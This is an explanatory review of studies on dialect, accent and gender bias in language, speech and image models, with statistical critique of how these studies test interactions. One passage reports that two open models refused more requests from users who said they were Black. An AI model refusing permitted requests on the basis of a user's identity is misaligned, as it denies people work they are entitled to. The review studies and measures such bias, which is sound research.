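Since 1933, psychologists have asked Americans to pick adjectives for ethnic groups from a list. For GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, the five adjectives most associated with African American English (AAE) included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among the five that people chose most often for African Americans in 1933. GPT-4's adjectives for AAE speakers included "suspicious" and "aggressive", but its adjectives for people described as Black in the prompt included "intelligent" and "ambitious".

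The models also made imaginary legal decisions in which the only evidence was a tweet supposedly written by the defendant.

| Decision | SAE text | AAE text |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction, all models | 62.1% | 68.7% |
| Conviction, GPT-4 | 35.3% | 49.8% |
| Death sentence, all models | 22.8% | 27.7% |
| Death sentence, GPT-4 | 6.2% | 10.5% |

Two of the smaller models showed the opposite pattern on death sentences. The models also matched AAE speakers with less prestigious jobs. Larger models had stronger dialect stereotypes than smaller ones. Training with human feedback seemed to improve what models wrote about Black people without changing how they responded to AAE, although this finding comes from comparing only GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

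To test whether models react badly to any unusual text, the team randomly changed letters and words in SAE tweets. The garbled text evoked the 1933 stereotypes about half as strongly as AAE did (0.048 against 0.097), even though it was much harder for the models to predict. AAE therefore has an effect of its own, but a general reaction to non-standard text may account for a good part of the total. The two effects are hard to separate because random garbling sometimes produces real features of AAE, such as a missing "is".

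### An accidental test of gender

Hofmann and colleagues set out to study race, but some of their prompts also mention gender. They used several wordings, including "He says", "She says" and "They say", so that the results would not depend on any one of them. The main results average over these wordings, so they do not show whether the dialect gap is larger for women or for men.

In the supplement, the correlation between a job's association with AAE and its prestige is about −0.51 for the "he" wording and −0.49 for the "she" wording, so AAE is associated with low-prestige jobs about equally for both.

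The models also tended to give more death sentences to female defendants in both dialects, but this does not show a bias against women. Before counting decisions, the team adjusted each wording for the model's preference between the two penalties when the prompt contained no tweet. This adjustment suits comparisons of dialects within one wording, but it removes any preference that came from the word "she" itself. The useful comparison would be between the dialect gap for "she" and the gap for "he", which is the interaction.

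When the prompt mentions only "a person", a model might still respond as if the speaker were a man. The invisibility hypothesis, that people picture a typical Black person as male, predicts this. A measured bias against AAE speakers could then be mostly a bias against Black men. Adjectives like "loud" and "aggressive" don't settle the question, because they are also stereotypes of Black women. To tell, researchers have to state the speaker's gender or check which gender the model assumes.

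### Dialect compared with names

The bias against AAE that Hofmann and colleagues found also appears in newer models. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models worked as *annotators*, answering yes-or-no questions about short texts, such as whether the writer seemed intelligent.

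One experiment changed only the first name in a self-introduction, and the other rewrote introductions from SAE into AAE. The table shows the change in the share of "yes" answers, averaged over the 19 models.

| Question | Black name instead of white name | AAE instead of SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Hireable | +3.1 points | −30.5 points |
| Educated speaker | −2.0 points | −68.8 points |
| Professional tone | −0.9 points | −77.4 points |
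| Self-disciplined | −6.0 points | −14.8 points |

On hireability, all 19 models leaned towards Black names and against AAE, though the preference for Black names was not significant in any single model. Törnberg suggests that developers have trained models not to penalise Black names, which outsiders can easily check, and have paid less attention to dialect. An audit that used only names could therefore find a slight preference for Black applicants in a model that marks down AAE speakers heavily.

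Some of the difference probably comes from the strength of the cue. The name experiment changed one word, while the dialect experiment applied up to nine features of AAE throughout a text. Hofmann and colleagues found that sentences with at least three such features evoked stereotypes more than twice as strongly as sentences with one. Some questions are also better evidence of bias than others. Many people would call AAE less "professional" because employers expect SAE, so an annotator that rates it lower may be reflecting a social convention. Lower ratings of the writer's intelligence or hireability are harder to excuse. The dialect results for introductions also rest on only 15 pairs of texts, regardless of how many models rated them.

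Törnberg used 20 women's names and 20 men's names for each ethnic group, and always compared names of the same gender. But the 2,964 significance tests pool women and men within each combination of model, question and ethnicity. Since the data are public, another researcher could calculate the interaction between race and gender from the name experiment. The dialect experiment did not vary gender.

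Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave nine models matched reasoning questions in AAE and SAE. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity identified the dialect at least 99% of the time. Elle also found that newer models, including GPT-5.5, still reason less accurately when the question is in AAE.

### Dialect compared with a stated identity

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) found that two open models refused more requests when users said they were Black, but fewer when the request was in dialect. Every user with a stated identity was a man, so the study doesn't compare genders.

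German dialects show a different pattern. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to judge two writers, one using standard German and the other a regional dialect such as Bavarian. The prompt either just stated how each person writes or showed the same Wikipedia passage in both forms. The models then assigned adjectives to the writers or made decisions about them, such as which should apply for work as a psychiatrist and which as a farmworker.

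Nearly all the models linked dialect with being uneducated, careless and rural. Naming the dialect usually produced more bias than using it. In the models' decisions, naming and using the dialect had significantly different effects in 52 of 60 comparisons, and naming had the larger effect in 88% of these.

This seems to contradict Hofmann and colleagues, who found that models judged a group more favorably when the prompt named it. However, their prompts named a race, which developers train models to treat carefully. Developers probably pay less attention to how models treat a way of speaking, which is what Bui and colleagues named. A closer comparison would tell a model that someone speaks African American English without showing it any text in that dialect.

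The German bias scores are also hard to compare with other results. They run from −1 to 1, and several models scored above 0.9. Each model had to choose between two people, so a slight but consistent preference could produce a score near 1.

A dialect can also suggest prestige, not only race. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, separated the two by adding two kinds of Nigerian English. Educated people use Nigerian Standard English in formal settings, while Nigerian Pidgin is widely spoken but often dismissed as "broken English". Abdullah and Orji tested ten open models on adjectives that matter in housing, such as "reliable" and "shady".

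All ten models penalised both AAE and Nigerian Pidgin compared with SAE. Nigerian Standard English did better than SAE when the model judged a possible tenant, but worse as the relationship became closer, as with a roommate. If the models had reacted only to Nigerian identity, they should have treated the two Nigerian varieties similarly. The penalty for AAE may therefore be partly a penalty for low prestige, which is closely related to social class.

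The evidence has limits. A language model wrote the Nigerian versions, although two native speakers checked them. The study produced more than half a million scores, according to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), but they all come from 260 sets of sentences.

### The gender that models give to dialect speakers

The German study also offers a little evidence about assumed gender. In the decision task, the models wrote short profiles of the two people before choosing between them. Bui and colleagues looked for words that were more common in the dialect speakers' profiles than in the standard speakers'. They noticed that one model, Llama-3.1 8B, tended to make the dialect speakers male.

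They mention this in a single sentence among the study's limitations, so it is a lead to follow up. They also note that German dialect speakers are disproportionately male, so the model may have learned a fact about Germany rather than a general association between dialect and men. AAE would make a better test of the invisibility hypothesis. A researcher could ask a model to continue a story about someone who speaks AAE and count the pronouns it uses for that person.

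People do respond to dialect and gender together. Abdullah and Orji describe telephone audits from 2001 in which callers of different races, classes and genders asked about homes to rent. White middle-class callers were treated best, and Black women who spoke the vernacular fared worst on every measure. That ranking fits double jeopardy but, as with firms A and B, does not by itself show an interaction.

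Real conversations contain clues to both race and gender. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) used 8,011 chatbot conversations by 1,396 people who had given their gender and ethnicity, placing each conversation before a new question, such as what starting salary the user should ask for. Two open models recommended higher salaries after conversations with women than with men, and lower salaries after conversations with people who were not white than with white people.

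The main results treat gender and ethnicity separately, so they do not show what figure Black women got. The conversations also differed in both subject and style, so a user who had asked about childcare might get different salary advice because of the topic.

Very few studies cross dialect with gender. Only one of the experiments on models described in this section was designed to do so, and it tested an image generator.

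### DrawL: dialect in requests for pictures

In *DrawL*, Williams, Fitzmorris and colleagues (2024) asked whether the dialect of a prompt changes the people in the resulting picture. They took prompts that employees had typed while testing a company's image generator and edited each one to describe a person. They then made an AAE version of each prompt, aiming to change no more than two words. The lead author, a native speaker of both dialects, edited all the prompts.

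This gave 607 pairs, each using one of nine AAE constructions. Each pair had three versions, about "a man", "a woman" and "a person", making 1,821 pairs in all. The team generated four images from each prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4. That model dates from 2022, and newer ones may behave differently. A classifier then rated each figure's skin tone on the Monk scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest).

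They measured the effect of dialect with *Cramér's V*, which compares two sets of counts, here the number of figures with each skin tone in the SAE images and in the AAE images. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. For two dialects,

V = √(χ² / N)

where N is the number of figures and χ², the chi-squared statistic, grows as the counts move away from what one would expect if dialect made no difference. Williams and colleagues call an effect weak from 0.1, moderate from 0.2 and relatively strong from 0.4.

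| Construction | Example of the change | Men | Women | Unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Finna" | "is about to break" → "finna break" | 0.816 | 0.756 | 0.594 |
| Completive "done" | "climbed" → "done climbed" | 0.502 | 0.428 | 0.446 |
| Habitual "be" | "camps" → "be camping" | 0.350 | 0.463 | 0.472 |
| Null copula | "who is real cute" → "who real cute" | 0.205 | 0.288 | 0.283 |
| "Ain't" | "is not" → "ain't" | 0.197 | 0.219 | 0.276 |
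| Invariant "don't" | "doesn't look" → "don't look" | 0.149 | 0.214 | 0.124 |
| Negative concord | "won't ever end" → "won't never end" | 0.148 | 0.246 | 0.220 |
| Quotative "all" | "says" → "is all" | 0.139 | 0.132 | 0.259 |
| Double modal | "should" → "should ought to" | 0.136 | 0.243 | 0.194 |
| All nine together | | 0.288 | 0.305 | 0.251 |

Overall, AAE prompts produced people with darker skin. "Finna" had by far the largest effect, perhaps because it is a distinctive word, whereas most of the other constructions rearrange or repeat common words.

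"Ain't" and double modals instead made skin tone slightly lighter. Williams and colleagues suggest that this is because white speakers in the Ozarks and the Southeast also use them. This explanation does not fit well, because their appendix lists completive "done" and the group of constructions that includes "finna" as common in Ozark and Appalachian English too, yet both made skin darker.

### Do women's images change more than men's?

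The effect was at least moderate for eight of the nine constructions when the prompt mentioned a woman, but for only four when it mentioned a man. Williams and colleagues suggest that the generator may be less sensitive to small changes in wording when it draws men, which would mean that dialect and gender interact.

However, V is above zero even when dialect has no effect, because two random samples of images never match exactly. Williams and colleagues chose V partly because they believed that sample size does not affect it, but its value under pure chance does depend on sample size. With two dialects and ten skin tones, χ² averages 9 by chance. If the 607 prompts are spread evenly over the nine constructions, each construction has about 67 prompts for each gender, or about 540 images across the two dialects. With one figure per image,

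typical V by chance = √(9 / 540) ≈ 0.13

Chance alone would produce a V above 0.18 about one time in twenty. The four smallest effects for men, from 0.136 to 0.149, are therefore what we would expect if those constructions made no difference. The same is true of quotative "all" for women. These figures are approximate because the real prompts may be unevenly spread and some images may contain several people or none.

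A simple correction subtracts 9/540, the amount expected by chance, from V² before taking the square root. After this correction, six constructions have at least a moderate effect for women and three do for men. Two of the six only just qualify, at about 0.21.

Much of the remaining contrast depends on the choice of cut-off. "Ain't" had a V of 0.197 for men, just below the cut-off of 0.2, and 0.219 for women, just above it. If the cut-off for the uncorrected figures were 0.3, the count would be three constructions for each gender.

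Comparing effect sizes is better than counting how many constructions pass a threshold. The effect was larger for women in six constructions and for men in three. It averaged 0.33 for women and 0.29 for men, and a paired t-test on the nine differences gives a p-value of about 0.15. For all nine constructions together, the effects are 0.305 and 0.288, a difference of 0.017 with a standard error of about 0.02. The data therefore do not show that women's images change more than men's.

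A more basic problem is that V doesn't show the direction of an effect. Suppose a construction made women's skin lighter and men's skin darker by the same amount. V could be identical for both, even though dialect had opposite effects on them. Testing for an interaction requires a signed measure, such as the change in average skin tone.

Williams and colleagues do report such a reversal. With double modals and invariant "don't", they describe a shift towards darker skin for men and lighter skin for women. But the effects for men, 0.136 and 0.149, are close to the chance level, and they warn that the reversal might disappear with more images. They also describe the overall shift for "don't" inconsistently, as darker in one place and lighter in another.

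Dialect clearly changed skin tone for both women and men. The overall V is about 0.3 for each gender, compared with about 0.04 expected by chance. We can't tell from these data whether the effect was larger for one gender than the other.

### The missing measurement of gender

The abstract of *DrawL* claims that small changes in grammar can shift both the skin tone and the gender of the people in the images, but nothing in the paper supports the claim about gender. The main text measures only skin tone. The appendix graphs also show only skin tone, for all prompts together and separately for men, women and people of unspecified gender.

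The prompts about "a person" would have been ideal for testing whether the model's typical AAE speaker is male. If the generator drew more men when the prompt was in AAE, that would be good evidence for this. The researchers already had the images and only needed to record the apparent gender of each figure.

One of the printed examples would confound such a test because the AAE prompt specifies a woman, while the SAE prompt leaves gender open. The SAE prompt describes a person doing chemistry and continues "they know what they are doing", which becomes "she knows what she is doing" in the AAE version. The change breaks the two-word limit, and AAE grammar does not require it. If other pairs contain the same error, the AAE images could include more women for reasons unrelated to dialect. Checking the pronouns before reusing the prompts to study gender would catch this.

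### Harm or fitting personalisation?

Is it bad for an image generator to respond to dialect at all? Williams and colleagues set out both sides.

One argument in favour of the shift in skin tone is that it is an expected result of training and adds no new harm. People often caption their pictures online in the language they speak, so a model learns which kinds of language accompany which kinds of people. The shift may even be welcome, because someone who writes in AAE might find pictures of Black people more relatable and trust the system more.

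One objection to linking dialect with skin tone is that the generator draws fewer dark-skinned people when the prompt isn't in AAE. The paper compares this to seeing no need to draw a Black doctor unless a Black person asks for one. The link can also reinforce stereotypes, because people who are not Black sometimes imitate AAE, including to mock it. Users who want more varied pictures may also have to change how they write.

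The second case is stronger. Many Black Americans do not speak AAE, and many who do switch to SAE when they use a machine, so personalisation by dialect would miss them. It would also be erratic, because "finna" makes skin darker and "ain't" makes it slightly lighter. Requests also don't usually describe the person typing them. When someone asks in AAE for a picture of a surgeon, their dialect gives no information about the surgeon.

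Still, the harm depends on what the generator draws by default. If ordinary SAE prompts already produced a realistic mix of people, a modest response to dialect would matter less. The defence also applies only to things that people might reasonably want tailored to them, which doesn't include conviction rates.

### Hedging in job interviews

Some styles of speech are linked more with gender than with race. One is *hedging*, the use of phrases such as "I think", "perhaps" and "sort of" to make a statement less definite. Linguists have often found that women hedge more than men.

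In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) tested whether models mark candidates down for hedging. They wrote a hedged answer and a confident answer to each of 100 interview questions, keeping the content the same. Seven models scored sets of ten answers on a five-point scale and then decided whether the candidate should advance.

Confident answers averaged 3.276 and hedged answers 2.610. All seven models scored confident answers higher and rejected hedging candidates more often. The abstract reports that hedged scores were 25.6% lower, but by these averages they were about 20% lower. Confident scores were 25.5% higher than hedged ones (0.666/2.610), which is close to the abstract's figure.

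The answers may not have had the same content. "I think the server failed" expresses more doubt than "the server failed", and an interviewer could reasonably care about that. The paper also describes the answers as rewritten by GPT-4o in one place and as written by people in another, so it is unclear who wrote them.

The penalty for hedging would probably produce only a small gap between women and men. The paper cites a study of job interviews in which women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men used 20.32, a difference of less than two. Suppose that the hedged answers contained hedges at the women's rate, that the confident answers contained none, and that each hedge cost the same. Women would then score lower than men by

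0.666 × (22.1 − 20.32) / 22.1 ≈ 0.05 points

on the five-point scale. If the hedged answers contained more hedges than real women use, as seems likely in text written to show the style, the gap would be smaller still. Even so, 0.05 points could matter for candidates close to a cut-off, and it would affect women in every interview that the model scored.

The main experiment varied how candidates spoke but not who they were, so it cannot show whether the same hedge hurts a woman more than a man, or whether confidence helps them equally. May and colleagues tested for a double bind in which people find successful women less likable than equally successful men. Because of this bind, a woman who stopped hedging might gain less than a man. A direct test would attach the same two answers to names of Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and compare the hedging penalty across the four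 groups.

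## Accent and gender in speech systems

Most of the dialect experiments either ignored gender or stated it in the prompt, but a voice usually reveals it. Pitch is one of listeners' most reliable cues for telling women's voices from men's, and pronunciation suggests a speaker's home region, class or first language. Researchers can therefore compare women and men within each accent without adding a label.

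Older voice assistants work in two stages. A speech recogniser turns the recording into text, and a language model responds to the text. The language model does not receive the audio, so accent and gender affect its answer mainly through recognition mistakes. Newer speech language models process the audio directly, so they could respond differently to two speakers even when they recognise both speakers' words correctly.

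### Word error rate

Researchers usually score a recogniser by its word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the software replaced with others, D the number it dropped, I the number it added, and N the number the person said. If someone says "the dog jumped over the fence" and the software writes "so the dogs jumped over fence", it has made three errors in six words, one of each kind, so the rate is 50%. The rate can exceed 100% because the software can add any number of words.

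### YouTube captions

*Gender and Dialect Bias in YouTube's Automatic Captions* (Tatman, 2017) used videos from an internet trend in which people say where they are from and read out words that English speakers pronounce in different ways, such as "caramel" and "pajamas". The sample had eight women and eight men from each of California, Georgia, New England, New Zealand and Scotland.

The captions were least accurate for Scottish speakers, and less accurate for women than for men. The interaction between gender and dialect was also significant. The gender gap was large in New Zealand and New England and smaller elsewhere, and the captions were not reliably better for women in any region. Because only the size of the gap changed, the interaction may depend on the scale used to measure accuracy. Each group also had only eight speakers.

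Pitch was an obvious possible cause, so Tatman recorded one woman reading the list, shifted its pitch up and down by as much as 60 hertz, and uploaded all seven versions. YouTube made only 9 errors in 434 words, a rate of 0.02 (reported in the paper as 0.002). With so few errors, the test could hardly have detected an effect of pitch. Tatman thought unbalanced training data was a more likely cause, and noted that about 69% of the speech in TIMIT, a widely used collection of recordings, comes from men.

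Later the same year, Tatman and Kasten (2017), in *Effects of Talker Dialect, Gender & Race on Accuracy of Bing Speech*, did not replicate the gender gap. They found no reliable difference between women and men on either YouTube or Microsoft's Bing Speech, although YouTube's error rates did differ by dialect and race. This second study covered only American English, so it did not test speakers from New Zealand, where one of the two largest gaps had been. Still, the evidence that speech recognition works worse for women in general is weak.

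### Five commercial recognisers

The best-known audit in this area, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), found the opposite. The researchers ran interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans through speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They cut the interviews into short clips and matched 2,141 clips of Black speakers to the same number of clips of white speakers by age, gender and length. The error rates below are averaged over the five systems.

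| Speakers | Men | Women | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 41% | 30% | −11 points |
| White | 21% | 17% | −4 points |

interaction = (30 − 41) − (17 − 21) = −7 points

The recognisers did worse on men in both racial groups, and the gender gap was 7 points larger among Black speakers. The racial gap was 20 points among men and 13 among women. Black men fared worst, which contradicts double jeopardy and matches the pattern that the subordinate male target hypothesis predicts.

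The gender gap is also larger among Black speakers when measured as a ratio, though the difference is less striking. Black men's error rate was 1.37 times Black women's, and white men's was 1.24 times white women's. The published standard errors imply a standard error of about 0.9 points for the 7-point interaction between race and gender. That is too small, because it seems to treat the clips as independent when each speaker supplied dozens of them. If the true standard error were three times as large, the interaction in points would still be significant, but the difference in ratios would not.

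The recognisers performed worst for Black men. Koenecke and colleagues found that the racial gap came mostly from the sound of the speech rather than from vocabulary or grammar. They compared recordings of 206 short phrases, such as "and then a lot of the", that a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said. Error rates were still roughly twice as high for the Black speakers.

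A linguist then counted features of African American English in 150 clips. Men used 0.13 features per word and women 0.096, which fits the men's higher error rate. But the difference is only about one and a half standard errors by the paper's figures, so it could be chance. Koenecke and colleagues also cite earlier findings that men speak more informally in conversation, with shorter pronunciations and more stumbles. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2026) links the errors of four commercial recognisers to particular features of speech across four ethnic groups. Running that analysis separately for women and men would test both explanations better.

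Differences in where the speakers lived also complicate the comparison. The white speakers all lived in California, and the Black speakers lived in North Carolina, Washington, D.C., and Rochester, New York. Black speakers in Rochester, who used few features of AAE, had error rates close to those of the white Californians. In a regression that adjusted for age and clip length, the gender gap remained substantially larger among Black speakers. The regression did not adjust for town, so a different mix of towns among the men and the women could explain part of that difference.

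These errors matter most when another program uses the transcript. In Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025), Koenecke said that many Fortune 100 companies use HireVue, which transcribes and scores recorded job interviews. HireVue told Axios that its assessments help ensure a fair evaluation of every candidate. At the 2020 error rates, a 200-word answer would contain about 82 mistakes if a Black man gave it and 34 if a white woman did. Recognisers have improved much since then, so the current numbers should be much lower, but they may still differ between groups.

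### A gender gap that changes direction

Harris, Mgbahurike and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Gender and Dialect Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested eight publicly downloadable speech recognisers on 13 hours of podcasts. They hired people familiar with the dialects to correct the transcripts, because an annotator who doesn't know a dialect may mark correct output as wrong. Three of the models show the pattern.

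| Model | AAE, men | AAE, women | SAE, men | SAE, women | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper base | 33.0% | 21.8% | 20.0% | 22.2% | −13.4 points |
| Whisper medium | 35.3% | 16.6% | 17.9% | 20.0% | −20.8 points |
| HuBERT | 57.5% | 31.8% | 22.5% | 32.3% | −35.5 points |

All eight models made fewer errors on women's speech than on men's in African American English (AAE) and more in Standard American English (SAE), so the interaction between gender and dialect does not depend on the scale. Error rates were also lower for women in Chicano English and in Spanglish, which mixes English with Spanish. Some error rates for men in these two varieties were very high, up to 171% for one small version of Whisper. Small Whisper models sometimes repeated a word over and over, in one case writing "Yeah, yeah" more than thirty times.

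The confounds are serious, however. Only 10 speakers used AAE, compared with 52 who used SAE. 87% of the samples from women who spoke AAE included some switching between varieties, while none of the men's did. If the women spoke partly in SAE, their lower error rates are weaker evidence of a gender difference.

Harris and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 800 clips from CORAAL, an archive of interviews with Black Americans. All eight models again made fewer errors on women's speech than on men's. Whisper medium, for example, had an error rate of 15.2% for women and 20.3% for men. In recordings from the European Parliament, error rates for women and men were about equal. The CORAAL result supports the finding for African American English, but it isn't independent of the 2020 audit, whose Black speakers also came from CORAAL.

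The two studies differ on whether speech recognisers work better for women or men among white or SAE speakers, but both find that women's advantage is larger, or exists only, among Black or AAE speakers. The interaction between gender and race or dialect therefore replicates better than the main effect of gender, which is unusual.

### Models that answer speech directly

Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Voice Behind the Words*, looked at the quality of the answer instead of the transcript. They wrote 40 questions covering eight everyday situations, and a second version of each with hesitations. A voice-cloning program read all 80 in twelve voices, a woman's and a man's for each of six accents: Chinese, Eastern European, Indian, Latin American, mainstream US and Southern British. Three speech language models answered each recording, giving 2,880 replies. Another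 model, Gemini 3 Flash, rated the text of each reply from 1 to 5 with no information about the voice that had prompted it.

Accent had no significant main effect on helpfulness (p = 0.33). But replies to the Eastern European woman averaged 3.15 on a five-point scale, the lowest of the twelve, and replies to the Eastern European man averaged 0.38 points higher. The next largest gap in men's favour was 0.18, for Latin American accents. The gap favoured women for US and Southern British accents, and the Southern British woman had the highest score, 3.62. The gender gap therefore differed by more than 0.38 points between the Eastern European and Southern British accents.

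The models were not rude to anyone, and 88% of the respectfulness judgements in direct comparisons between accents were ties. Replies with low ratings were mostly short and generic, with a median length of 269 characters, compared with 517 for good replies. A user who saw only their own reply would have no way to notice that others got better ones.

Human listeners show a similar pattern. Researchers at the Australian National University asked 153 listeners to rate how employable 30 speakers sounded. *Double disadvantage* reports that a foreign accent, particularly a Russian one, counted against women but did not affect men in the same way. *Unfair accent bias making hiring harsh on women* reports that women with non-Anglo accents got the lowest ratings and Anglo women the highest, above Anglo men. If speech models have learned this prejudice from people, we would expect the result for Eastern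 European women.

### Twelve voices are not enough

Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues conclude that accent effects vary by gender, but they report no test of the interaction. Their design makes such a test very hard because it has only one voice for each combination of accent and gender. If the models respond badly to the Eastern European woman, the cause could be her accent and gender together, or it could be something else about her voice or the way the program cloned it. They acknowledge that they can't fully separate these causes.

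The twelve averages run from 3.15 to 3.62, about the range that twelve random draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.14 would typically cover. If voices varied by that much regardless of accent or gender, a rough calculation suggests that the largest of six gender gaps would typically be about 0.33 points and would reach 0.38 about a third of the time. Asking more questions would not help, because there are too few voices.

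The study also had 18 people choose the best and worst replies from sets of four. They ranked replies to Eastern European and Chinese accents significantly below replies to US ones, which is decent evidence that replies to those particular voices were worse. According to the paper, people detected sharper intersectional disparities than the AI judge did, but the human results it reports compare only accents.

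The three models also differ a lot. LFM2-Audio, the smallest, had a gap of 0.59 points between its best-served accent (Southern British) and its worst (Eastern European). When asked to transcribe the recordings, it had a word error rate of 15% for the first and 57% for the second. Some of those errors came from answering the question instead of transcribing it, but the model may also have misheard the Eastern European speakers more often. Qwen3-Omni, the strongest of the three, transcribed every accent well and had a gap of 0.14. It produced 4 of the 879 replies that scored 1 or 2. The interaction is an average over all three models, so it may be weak evidence about better ones.

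### What synthetic voices control, and what they may distort

In the podcasts, women and men talked about different topics and mixed dialects to different degrees. With voice cloning, researchers control the exact words spoken, so neither topic nor grammar can explain a difference in the replies.

But a clone may not keep the accent. When prompted to name the accent in 180 recordings, the three models output "mainstream US English" 171 times. The models may be bad at naming accents, or the clones may have sounded fairly American. Whisper, a separate recogniser, had almost the same error rate for every accent, between 10.8% and 11.5%. The team took this as a sign that the recordings were equally clear. That may be right, but it could also mean that cloning had weakened the accents, since accents usually affect recognisers. *Investigating Accent Bias in AI Intelligibility of L2 English Accents*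 (2026) found that the accuracy of Siri and Google Assistant varied with the speaker's first language, though human listeners showed no such bias. The team's paper describes no test of whether people could hear the accents in the cloned recordings.

If so, the study would underestimate accent bias. Cloning could also exaggerate the bias if the program makes more odd noises when imitating some voices than others. Because the words stay fixed, the method captures pronunciation but not the vocabulary and grammar that often come with an accent.

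*VIBE* (2026) avoids these distortions by using real recordings to test speech models on several open-ended tasks. It finds that accent affects answers most when models give advice and least when they review a job candidate. A second set of recordings, from 24 speakers with different first languages, produced the same pattern and a similar ranking of the models (a correlation of 0.76). Accent bias is therefore not just a product of cloning, though these results don't cover how accent combines with gender.

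The choice of task can also create or hide an interaction. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) tested nine models and found them fairly robust to speakers' demographics but very sensitive to the order of the answer options. Its figures for one version of the speech model Voxtral show how the effects of demographics and option order can be confused. With the options in their original order, the model was 0.5 points more accurate for women than for men with both British and Indian accents, so the interaction was zero. With the options reversed, it was 3.5 points more accurate for men than for women with British accents, but 1 point more accurate for women than for men with Indian accents, which is an interaction of 4.5 points on the same questions.

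A better experiment would clone several dozen real voices for each combination of accent and gender, have people confirm that they can hear both the accent and the gender, and ask open-ended questions. It could also shift the pitch and resonance of each recording so that the same speaker is heard as a woman in one version and a man in the other. The comparison between women and men would then not depend on which speakers the researchers recorded.

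## Tests that state a person's gender, race or class

Researchers can state a person's identity in the prompt, as in "The Black woman works as a", so that the model doesn't have to infer it from a voice or dialect. They can then give every group the same number of prompts and include attributes such as wealth and religion, which names and accents convey poorly. However, people rarely describe one another this way. A prompt full of labels may trigger behavior learned in safety training, or resemble published bias tests in the model's training data.

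### The jobs GPT-2 gave to women and men

In *Bias Out-of-the-Box* (2021), Kirk, Jun and colleagues ran an early large experiment of this kind on the smallest version of GPT-2, a model that continues whatever text it receives. They wrote 28 unfinished sentences, such as "The Black woman works as a", and collected 7,000 completions of each. Two of the sentences said only "The man" or "The woman", and the rest added an ethnicity, religion, sexuality or political affiliation. Another 200 sentences began with a first name and got 1,000 completions each, bringing the total to 396,000 completions.

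For each common job, the team fitted a logistic regression. With only one ethnic group included, it would be

log odds of the job = b₀ + b₁(woman) + b₂(Black) + b₃(Black and woman)

where b₃ is the interaction. It measures how much the gender gap changes, in log odds, when the sentence also says "Black". The team fitted 262 of these regressions.

| Attribute crossed with gender | Jobs tested | Gender significant | Interaction significant, by group | Fit added by gender | Fit added by interactions |
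|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | 55 | 71% | 16% to 38% | 3.2 points | 0.4 points |
| Religion | 64 | 61% | 19% to 33% | 3.3 points | 0.4 points |
| Sexuality | 72 | 61% | 26% to 35% | 3.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Politics | 71 | 59% | 24% to 30% | 3.5 points | 0.5 points |

More of these terms were significant than the 5% or so expected by chance, so GPT-2 clearly had some interactions. But gender alone improved the fit about eight times as much as the interactions did, and each regression used tens of thousands of completions, enough for very small interactions to reach significance. A second model, XLNet, gave similar results, but all the completions for a group came from one sentence pattern, so the results may not hold for other wordings.

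The regressions compare "the Black woman" and "the Black man" with "the woman" and "the man", not with "the white woman" and "the white man". The difference between the gender gaps for Black and white people is therefore the interaction term for Black women minus the one for white women. The term for white women was significant for 16% of jobs, so adding the word "white" sometimes changed the gender gap too.

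GPT-2 also gave women a narrower range of jobs. Eight jobs made up half of women's results, compared with sixteen for men. Kirk and colleagues say that women's jobs were less diverse "especially for intersections", but this depends on whether an ethnicity or a religion is added. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is higher when a few jobs dominate. Adding an ethnicity raised it by about the same amount for men (0.933 to 0.939) and women (0.951 to 0.956), so the gender gap barely changed. Adding a religion lowered it slightly for men and raised it for women, widening the gap from 0.018 to 0.027.

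"Prostitute" was among the five most common jobs only for Black women, at 5%. The stereotype may not be specific to them, because the fifth most common job for Asian, Hispanic and white women had a share of 4%, and "prostitute" could have been just below that.

The team also compared GPT-2's output with 2019 data on US workers. The model exaggerated how concentrated women are in a few jobs. Its five most common jobs for women covered 41% of them, compared with 17% in the US data. For men, the figures were 24% and 14%. But within individual jobs, the model's gender split was usually less extreme than the real one. In jobs where fewer than a quarter of workers are women, it overestimated women's share by 8.7 percentage points on average.

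Kirk and colleagues describe the predictions as especially accurate for Asian and Black workers, but this is partly because these groups are smaller. They scaled each group's results to its share of the workforce, which gave a typical error of about 2 points for Asian women and 13 for white women. Asian women are about 3% of US workers, so an error of 2 points is large relative to their share.

### Confidence about pronouns

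Later work often gives a model a question with a right answer. In *coreference resolution*, for example, the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to. The WinoBias dataset tests this with sentences about jobs. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) gives the example "The physician hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed with clients". "She" must be the physician, but a model that relies on stereotypes might choose the secretary.

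*Investigating Intersectional Bias in Large Language Models* (Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) extended WinoBias into the WinoIdentity benchmark. The researchers added 25 demographic markers, covering ten attributes such as age, nationality and race, and combined each with two genders to produce 245,700 prompts. They measured how confident five models were in their answers, rather than counting mistakes, and compared that confidence between groups.

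The gaps reached 40% for attributes including body type, sexual orientation and socioeconomic status. In sentences that contradicted a job stereotype, models were least confident about people with two disadvantaged identities. This result fits double jeopardy, but two separate biases could also produce it.

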